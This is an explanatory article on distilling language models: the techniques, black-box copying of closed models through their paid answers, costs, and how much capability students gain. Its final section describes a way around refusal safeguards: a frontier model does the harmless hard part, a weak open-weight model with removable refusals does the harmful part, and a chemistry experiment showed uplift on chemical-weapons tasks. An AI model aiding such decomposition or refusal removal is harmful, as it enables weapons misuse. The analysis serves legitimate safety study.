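# How training on a stronger model's outputs spreads its capabilities, including dangerous ones

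## What is distillation, and why can a copy cost so much less than the original?

Distillation is the practice of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Developers usually do this to save money, because a large model costs a lot to run and a smaller one that has learned from it can do much of the same work for less. But anyone who can collect enough of a teacher's answers can try to train a student on them, even without owning the teacher. Abilities that one company spent billions of dollars to build, including dangerous ones, can therefore end up in a model that someone else controls.

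### What training changes in a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which usually number in the billions. During training, the trainer feeds in text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised it. The standard measure of error, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

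Developers train models in stages. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from Thinking Machines Lab, which sells access to training tools, separates pre-training from later stages that add specialist knowledge and shape behaviour such as following instructions. Pre-training builds up language use, broad reasoning and world knowledge through a very large training run on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small, chosen set of examples. Both use the same arithmetic, but fine-tuning starts from parameters that already encode grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, so a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a lot.

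Who can fine-tune a model depends on how its developer released it. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and alter them. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed provider, and customers send text in and get text back, usually paying by the token. In the copying that worries people most, the teacher is closed and the student is open-weight, though a company that has pre-trained its own model can use that as the student instead.

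### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean credited earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators for the basic idea. Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy, but serving that many models to the public costs too much, so they wanted one small model with most of the benefit.

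They observed that a trained model's output contains more than its best guess. A model that classifies pictures may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. An ordinary training label leaves out this information because it records only "BMW", with every other answer counted as equally wrong.

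To use the extra information, the trainer has to turn the teacher's raw scores into probabilities. Models produce a score $z_i$ for each option $i$, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary output, and raising $T$ flattens it.

Suppose the teacher receives a picture of a car and gives "car" a score of 4, "truck" 2 and "carrot" 0.

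| | car | truck | carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher at temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

(The middle row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) From the label, the student learns only that the picture shows a car. From the bottom row, it also learns that a truck is a much better wrong answer than a carrot, and roughly how confident to be. The ranking is already there at temperature 1, but the two wrong answers hold about 13% of the probability at that temperature and about 33% at temperature 2, so a student that gets their proportions wrong increases its loss more at temperature 2. The difference is drastic when the teacher is very confident. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Those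 probabilities contain information about the shape of the digit, but at temperature 1 they have almost no effect on training.

The procedure runs as follows. The trainer runs the teacher on a set of examples at a high temperature and records the probabilities $p_i$, the "soft targets". The student processes the same examples at the same temperature and produces its own probabilities $q_i$. The trainer then adjusts the student to reduce a weighted sum of two losses, where $y$ is the correct answer and $\alpha$ sets the balance:

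$$L = \alpha\, T^2 \Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-\alpha)\Big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary loss on the correct label at temperature 1, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving it considerably less weight. The corrections from soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes. After training, the student uses temperature 1.

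In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when they trained it the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the soft targets. The large teacher made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single number (the student's overall bias against answering "3"), it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, despite having trained on none. Its only information about 3s had come from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

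For a language model the options are tokens, and the trainer applies the same loss at every position in a text. Google trains some of its own models this way. Its technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives this kind of loss, without the temperature, for open-weight models that learn from a larger one. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach for the smaller models in the closed Gemini family, except that Google stores only a limited number of probabilities per position, because storing one for every token in the vocabulary takes too much space.

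### Training on the teacher's written answers

All of that requires the teacher's scores. The second form of distillation needs only its text.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, were working on machine translation. Ideally, they reasoned, a student should match the probabilities the teacher gives to whole sentences rather than to one word at a time. But the number of possible sentences is astronomical and nobody can add them all up. So they replaced the whole distribution with a single sentence that the teacher rates as highly probable. Their recipe has three steps: train a teacher, have it translate the whole training set, and train the student on those translations as if they were the correct ones. With $x$ for the input and $\hat{y}$ for the teacher's text, the loss is

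$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

which is the ordinary next-token loss again. Nothing in the student's training code has to change. Only the author of the examples does.

Kim and Rush found that training a student on only the teacher's chosen sentence worked, and their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. They acknowledged that one sentence looks like a poor substitute for a whole distribution. In their German–English experiment, the chosen sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

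Trainers today more often sample the teacher's answers than search for the most probable one, which closes part of the gap with the first form. If a teacher gives one token a 70% chance and another 30%, the first will appear about seven times in ten over many answers. Thinking Machines Lab states formally that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same training objective. The text therefore still carries the probabilities, but less efficiently than the scores do. If a developer withholds the scores, a copier can make up at least some of the lost efficiency by buying more answers.

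Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final answer. Training a student on these traces gives it examples of how to reach the answer, as well as the answer itself. Many developers hide the traces or show only a summary.

### Having the teacher grade the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on a strong teacher's answers sees few of the mistakes a weaker model makes, so it has few examples of how to continue after one. Once the student makes an early error, every later token depends on text unlike anything in its training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern to older work on imitation in robotics and control. If a learner errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ in situations the expert would encounter, its worst-case total error over $n$ steps grows in proportion to $\epsilon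 n^2$. Doubling the length can therefore quadruple the error, which is a problem for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

The remedy is to let the student write first, and Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, give the standard version. The student answers a prompt. The trainer runs the teacher over the student's text, mistakes and all, and records which probabilities the teacher gives for the next token at each position. The trainer then adjusts the student towards those probabilities, and the loop starts again with fresh attempts from the improved student. In symbols,

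$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{n} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big) \right]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. The important part is the subscript $y \sim p_{\text{student}}$, which means that the texts come from the student. In the first two forms they come from a fixed collection.

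The Thinking Machines Lab explainer illustrates such grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model does the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final number gets almost none because it follows from the earlier tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't locate the error this way because it rewards or penalizes the whole attempt according to its result. The explainer also cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which reached a higher mathematics score with 1,800 GPU hours of this training than with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

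### What a customer of a closed service can use

A paying customer gets a model's written answers, but usually not its full probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, notes that most frontier models (the most capable of their time) do not expose these scores, which leaves fine-tuning on text as the way to distill them.

There have been exceptions. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from an older small model, GPT-4.1 nano. For the GPT-5 series, a user in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support the feature. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but according to OpenAI's official reference page, *Create chat completion*, the available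 settings do differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Even a list covering a small part of the vocabulary can be useful, since Google trains its own smaller models on a truncated list too.

Grading a student model's attempts token by token requires the teacher's probability for each token, so a customer can't do it. A customer can still ask the teacher, in words, to mark or correct an attempt. Several methods go further and build a grading signal from the teacher's text alone. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which the customer collects several teacher answers to a prompt, has the current student write several of its own, scores the student's answers using information from the teacher's, and updates the student. The scores can come from a rubric, a list of criteria drawn from comparing the two sets of answers.

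Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, do it with a second model, a discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It gives each answer a score $D$, and its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{teacher's answer}) - D(\text{student's answer})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The discriminator trains to widen the difference between the two scores and the student trains to raise its own, so the standard rises as the student improves. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, the training set held 200,000 prompts, and at no point did the team have access to a single one of its probabilities. The students did better in their tests than students that trained on the same teacher's answers alone.

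Commercial developers may already be using a closed model this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against rubrics, providing rewards for training another model. The allegation rests on Anthropic's account of its own logs.

### Why the copy is cheaper

Frontier developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.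 The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Quoted training costs often cover only the final run, which is one source of the dispute over DeepSeek's stated figure.

So the original developer pays for pre-training and for the search, including the ideas that failed. The copier gets the results of that search through the original model's answers. A team that starts from an open-weight student doesn't pay for pre-training either, because the student's developer already has. The team pays only for the answers and a short training run.

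A follower that can skip the search should spend a larger share of its computing on final runs, but company accounts give mixed evidence of this. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of the largest of three copying campaigns, fits the prediction, and Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. The argument about who pays for the failures doesn't depend on this evidence, but nobody has yet measured the saving across whole companies.

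Copying costs have been published for some individual models. The best-known figures are from March 2023, when *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project, fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The team started with 175 example tasks written by people and had the OpenAI model produce more in the same style, ending with 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 chips, at an estimated cost of less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times, though they called the comparison limited in scale and diversity. The total of less than $600 covers only the copying, since Meta had already paid to train LLaMA.

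### The sum at today's prices

Teachers now write much longer answers, so the bill has grown. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists a price of $20 per million output tokens. If an answer with its working runs to 8,000 tokens, it costs 16 cents. At that assumed length, a set of 800,000 answers, the number that Thinking Machines Lab mentions for earlier students of DeepSeek's R1 model, comes to 6.4 billion tokens and **$128,000**. A small set of 1,000 answers costs **$160**. Both totals change in proportion to the assumed length.

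The training run adds little to the cost if the student is small. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts takes $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. At the chip speeds, utilisation and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume in their own estimates, this comes to very roughly 300 to 700 chip-hours, or $500 to $2,000. A student with ten times as many parameters would cost about ten times as much to train.

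OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost some 39,000 times as much as those 800,000 answers. That comparison flatters the copier, because the sum leaves out a lot:

- **The base model.** Somebody pre-trained the student. If it is open-weight the copier gets it free, but it was never free to make.
- **Staff.** People have to choose the questions, run the training and test the result, and failed attempts cost money here too.
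- **Filtering.** Some answers will be wrong or useless. If the copier throws away one in three, keeping 800,000 means buying 1.2 million, for $192,000.
- **Hidden reasoning.** A customer can pay for working it never sees. The software vendor eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* lists thinking tokens as billable output on the preceding Opus model. If 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens stayed hidden, the same $128,000 would buy only 2,000 tokens of usable text per answer.

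However, jobs that can wait for batch processing cost half as much, according to CloudZero's *Claude Opus 5 pricing*, another vendor's guide. That would bring the large set down to $64,000. The estimate also assumes a seller willing to sell for this purpose. Anthropic is not, and it launched Opus 5.5 with safeguards against distillation. Still, a small company could afford even ten times the total.

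### An ordinary technique

These methods are common. Besides Google's models, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, all from Chinese developers, as models trained with teacher-graded attempts in the later stages. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in the same post that accuses three companies of copying Claude, and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*, quotes a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that accuses Chinese companies of abusing distillation but also calls it a "legitimate and useful technique".

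Unauthorised distillation differs from the ordinary kind in that it violates the teacher's terms of use, though the training code can be identical. Companies and US agencies call it a "distillation attack" or "illicit" distillation. In 2023, Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, citing among their reasons that OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models.

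## How much of a teacher's ability does the student gain?

In 2023, student models seemed to perform nearly as well as their teachers. Alpaca roughly tied with its teacher in a blind comparison, and other teams claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Researchers at UC Berkeley then gave such students tests with right and wrong answers, which showed little of the apparent gain. Since 2025, students trained on reasoning traces have done very well on tests of this kind, first in mathematics and later in programming.

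People still disagree about where the gain comes from. Fine-tuning might mostly draw out ability that the student acquired in pre-training, in which case whoever released the student's weights also set the limit on how capable fine-tuning can make it. If the teacher's answers instead add ability the student never had, access to the teacher matters much more.

### The 2023 case against imitation

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA) on ChatGPT's answers. Their broad training set was free because many people had already posted their ChatGPT conversations online. It held about 50,000 conversations from the site ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord bots.

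About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. On standard tests of exam knowledge, programming and factual recall, the same students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model improved scores, but training on more ChatGPT answers didn't.

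The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. Before training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT used one. After the most training, it did so in 81%. When ChatGPT was asked the same thing twice, its second answer used a list in 83% of the cases where its first did. Nearly all the students' answers had an authoritative tone. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can easily mistake that tone for accuracy, and the team had left programming questions out of the human comparison because such workers couldn't judge them reliably.

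Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of a test called Natural Questions, and trained separate students on them.

| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 | 20 |
| After broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| After targeted imitation | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |

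The performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between an untrained student and a stronger reference model that training closes. Targeted imitation recovered 36% of the gap for the smaller student and 64% for the larger, while broad imitation widened it. But the 6,000 training questions can't have covered many of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from LLaMA learning to give short, direct answers from knowledge it already had.

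Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training, and that fine-tuning on a modest amount of data mainly teaches the model to use what it already knows. They warned that training a student on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. They advised open-model developers to build better base models instead of copying stronger models, but acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting and using a teacher's answers.

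### What reasoning traces changed

Two years later, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes fine-tuning six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, including the reasoning. The students had no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the percentage of problems that the Qwen students solved on the first try. AIME is a competition for strong high-school math students, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

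| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

These gains are large, and they are on tests where a model can't score well just by writing confidently. But DeepSeek overstated the results when it wrote that the smallest student outperformed the best closed models. That student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse than it on science and programming.

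DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, rewarding correct results in mathematics, programming and science. This model scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled student of the same size, and scored lower on every other benchmark in the comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is cheaper and better for small models, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

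Later comparisons don't all agree. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that distillation beat reinforcement learning, with only a small number of teacher examples. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the reverse in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The experiments used different questions, traces and reinforcement learning methods, so none of these results settles which approach is better in general. DeepSeek's experiment does show that training on a large set of good traces can improve a small model more than one serious attempt at reinforcement learning did.

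The training set can be small. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 examples. They collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for about 59,000 questions, then filtered for quality, difficulty and variety, removing any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, compared with the teacher's 60.0. The score reached 56.7 when the team also kept the model from ending its reasoning early by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

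The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a random 1,000 examples gave a score of 36.7 on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, about the same as training on the chosen 1,000, but used more than fifty times as much computing. Whether the examples were correct seems to have mattered much less. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the chosen 1,000 solutions to be right, and the team kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

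These later results don't quite refute Gudibande and colleagues. Between 2023 and 2025, training examples began to include reasoning traces, but base models also improved enormously, and the new students specialized in subjects that their training sets covered heavily. The 2023 results already suggested that better base models and targeted data would help. But Gudibande and colleagues listed problem solving among the abilities that imitation fails to improve, and they missed how much training on reasoning traces could improve it.

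### Which teacher, and which examples

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) of the OpenThoughts project tested these choices one at a time. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, typically fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples. The final recipe used 1.2 million examples and raised the model's average score over twelve benchmarks from 24.0 to 55.3. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.9 in the same evaluation.

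Some of the findings were counterintuitive. Filtering out wrong answers gave no significant improvement, whichever method the team tried, which is consistent with the *s1* results. Drawing questions from one or two excellent sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. Asking the teacher the same question many times was a good way to enlarge the training set, so someone copying a model doesn't need a new question for every example. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, even though it scored lower than R1 on the target benchmarks.

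### Coding agents and tool use

An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A trainer distils an agent by recording the teacher's whole run at a task, called a trajectory, and fine-tuning the student on it.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model. The student's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. It fixed 54.0% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 29.1%, and completed 26.2% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 7.5%. Gains were uneven on benchmarks that the team had held out during development. The student's score on a finance test rose from 9.3% to 44.0%, but its score on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, rose only from 28.9% to 32.4%.

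A teacher can also grade an agent's own attempts token by token. *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen teacher this way raised a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family from 35.9% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Pro. The gain was modest, but the student was already a competent programmer. Scoring a stored set of attempts once, instead of generating new ones throughout training, still improved on the starting model and cut computation by 59% to 73%. A variant of this method also worked between model families that split text into tokens differently.

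Distillation also combines well with reinforcement learning. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average on three agent benchmarks rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%, because the model succeeded too rarely for there to be much to reward. After a round of distillation, the average was 15.1%, and the same kind of reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%. So a copier can use the teacher to make a student good enough for reinforcement learning to work, then continue without the teacher. The experiment covered only that model size because the team lacked the computing power to test others.

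### Students that are too small and teachers that are too strong

A small student can't learn everything a large teacher can do. DeepSeek's Qwen students did better at each larger size, and the smallest scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that the 1,000 examples from *s1*, which greatly improved a model with 32 billion parameters, did not improve one with 0.5 billion.

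A better teacher isn't always an improvement either. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks and produced the weakest student, with an average of 11.9%, against roughly 18% for students of GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. (The differences among those three were too small to mean much.)

Excess strength is only one possible reason, since the form of the answers matters too. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that students trained on successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini got worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its action in the next. The students learned to produce turns of pure reasoning and stopped calling tools. Once the team joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed, the same data worked. Something similar could explain the poor results from using GPT-5.3-Codex as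 a teacher, whose full reasoning OpenAI doesn't show to customers. If so, someone copying the model could, with some effort, fix part of the problem by editing the data.

A teacher can also be too strong for its student, and editing the teacher's outputs doesn't fix this. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) trained many students from scratch to match teachers' next-token probabilities. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on, and the teacher's own loss. A better teacher lowers the student's loss until the student can no longer imitate it well. The student's loss then rises again, an effect known as the capacity gap.

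The same work compares distillation with ordinary training using the same amount of compute. If the teacher already exists, or many students will share it, distillation works better up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. If a teacher has to be trained for just one student, ordinary training generally works better. Anyone copying a closed model is in the first situation, because another company has already trained the teacher. The exact numbers don't carry over to copying, because these students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, while a copier usually fine-tunes on the teacher's text.

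### Does fine-tuning draw out ability or add it?

Muennighoff and colleagues thought their 1,000 examples drew out a reasoning ability that the model already had, because its trillions of tokens of pre-training data contained a great deal of reasoning. They suggested that fine-tuning "just activates it". It is hard to see how 1,000 solutions, nearly half of them wrong, could have taught a model competition mathematics from scratch.

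A single score can't test this idea, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries looks almost the same as one that never does. The usual remedy is to sample many answers and count the problem as solved if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will nearly always fail if it gets one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. A training method that only makes existing ability more reliable should therefore raise the score for one attempt and leave the score for hundreds of attempts roughly unchanged, while a method that adds ability should raise both.

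Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each got one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each got tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. For one benchmark, the team read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them.

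DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that a teacher can give a student new patterns of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning doesn't take a model beyond what its base model could already do.

That is good evidence that distillation can add ability, but it comes from a single student trained on 800,000 samples. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that distillation extended the range of problems a student could solve only when the examples included knowledge new to it. When the examples passed on only reasoning patterns, the student got better at the easier questions and worse at the hardest ones, much as it does under reinforcement learning. They also found that reinforcement learning led small models to produce good answers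 they had not produced before, so Yue and colleagues probably distinguish too sharply between the two methods.

The formula above counts each answer as one attempt, but a single answer from a distilled model can contain several. *ReJump* (2025), which maps the steps inside reasoning traces, found that distilled models adopt their teachers' reasoning patterns. Each solution a distilled model tries is less likely to be right than one the base model tries, but the distilled model scores higher because it tries more solutions, and more varied ones. Some of the student's lead over its base model may come from these extra attempts.

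On balance, small sets of traces seem to mostly draw out ability the student already has, while large sets can add some, particularly when they contain knowledge the student lacks. Drawing out existing ability still matters. A person who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one can't make use of a model that is right once in a hundred attempts. If training makes the model right most of the time, that person gains a practical ability, even if the model's weights already contained it.

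### What moves easily and what may not

A student model picks up its teacher's format, tone and habits of step-by-step work most easily, because every training example demonstrates them. After training on thousands of cases of checking a result or trying another approach, the student can apply these habits to problems outside the training set.

A student can't derive an obscure date or the properties of a rare compound from other examples, so each fact has to be in the data or already in the student. The scores of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student reflect this. It recovered about 86% of the gap to R1 in mathematics, but about 58% in science, where knowledge counts for more. These percentages use a rough starting point, the scores of 26.7 on AIME and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond that Muennighoff and colleagues list for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen's model of that size. The OpenThoughts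 student shows a wider split. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 8.0 to 53.3, while its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic fields, fell from 12.7 to 10.2. Both of those last scores are so low that the drop means little, but training on 1.2 million examples clearly brought no improvement on that test.

This limit applies to general knowledge. Kim and colleagues' result on new knowledge suggests that someone who wants the facts of one narrow field can ask the teacher for exactly those.

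How much ability a student gains at long autonomous work is harder to judge, because few people have tried to distil it. *MindForge* (2026) reports that in earlier training sets for coding agents, 95% of the trajectories fit within about 32,000 tokens, and most are small repairs to existing code. Its own trajectories, which build a program from start to finish, average 182 turns and run to as many as 272,000 tokens. Small errors have much more time to accumulate over such a run, and examples are scarcer because a teacher can only demonstrate tasks it finishes. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which trains a 2-billion-parameter model to operate ordinary software, gave the teacher up to four tries at each of 10,000 tasks and kept the successes, which came to roughly 2,000 trajectories. This shortage will ease as teachers get better at long tasks.

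### How benchmark scores overstate the gain

Tests with right answers avoid the mistake the crowd workers made in 2023, but they can be too small to measure differences precisely. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on their 1,000 examples with training on the full 59,000, the 95% interval for the difference on AIME ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

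Many training sets also contain many questions similar to those on the test. The pool for *s1* included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. The team removed questions that overlapped with the test, which prevents copying, but a student trained on decades of one competition will still look stronger on it than it is elsewhere. In Guha and colleagues' evaluation, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student fell from 51.3 on the 2024 AIME to 38.0 on the 2025 one, while its teacher, R1, fell only from about 80 to 75 in DeepSeek's tests. The AIME has so few questions that this difference is only weak evidence of the effect.

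A student's score also depends on how the tester runs the model. DeepSeek reports 49.1 on GPQA Diamond for that same student, while Guha and colleagues measured 33.2. This 16-point gap is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

For agents, part of the gain comes from learning to operate the test software. Raoof and colleagues found that the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 5.3% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks with the software they used for training, and 13.2% of the benchmark with the software that suited it best. A student trained with the first software will seem to have gained more programming skill than it did, because some of its improvement comes from learning where to put its commands.

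Distilled reasoners also write far more before they answer, so comparing one with a base model that answers immediately measures the effect of extra computation as well as ability. In *s1*, making the model reason for longer added almost 7 points with no further training. Extra computation doesn't explain the student's whole advantage, though, because the base model couldn't catch up even with a majority vote over 64 of its answers.

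These difficulties also affect political arguments. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in smaller systems, which can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A finished model's benchmark scores can't be used to settle the disagreement, because they reflect the combined effects of the base model, the teacher's answers and the developer's own reinforcement learning.

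## Can harmful ability pass from a teacher that refuses harmful requests?

The student models described so far learned from answers to questions their teachers did not refuse. Developers train frontier models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, separate models that block dangerous text. Even if these safeguards blocked every dangerous answer, a student trained on millions of harmless ones could still gain dangerous ability, because much of that ability is ordinary skill put to a bad use.

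The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a single chemistry experiment. Training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a model that refuses harmful requests closed roughly 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and a stronger one on chemical-weapons tasks. The gain appears to be real, but it was measured in written answers, and nobody has shown how much it would help in a laboratory.

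### Two safe models, one harmful result

The idea behind the experiment goes back to Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time misses a whole class of misuse. Many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that isn't. A frontier model will do the hard part for anyone. A weak open-weight model can't do the hard part, but it will do the easy one, because its refusals are weaker and its users can remove them. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, also finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.)

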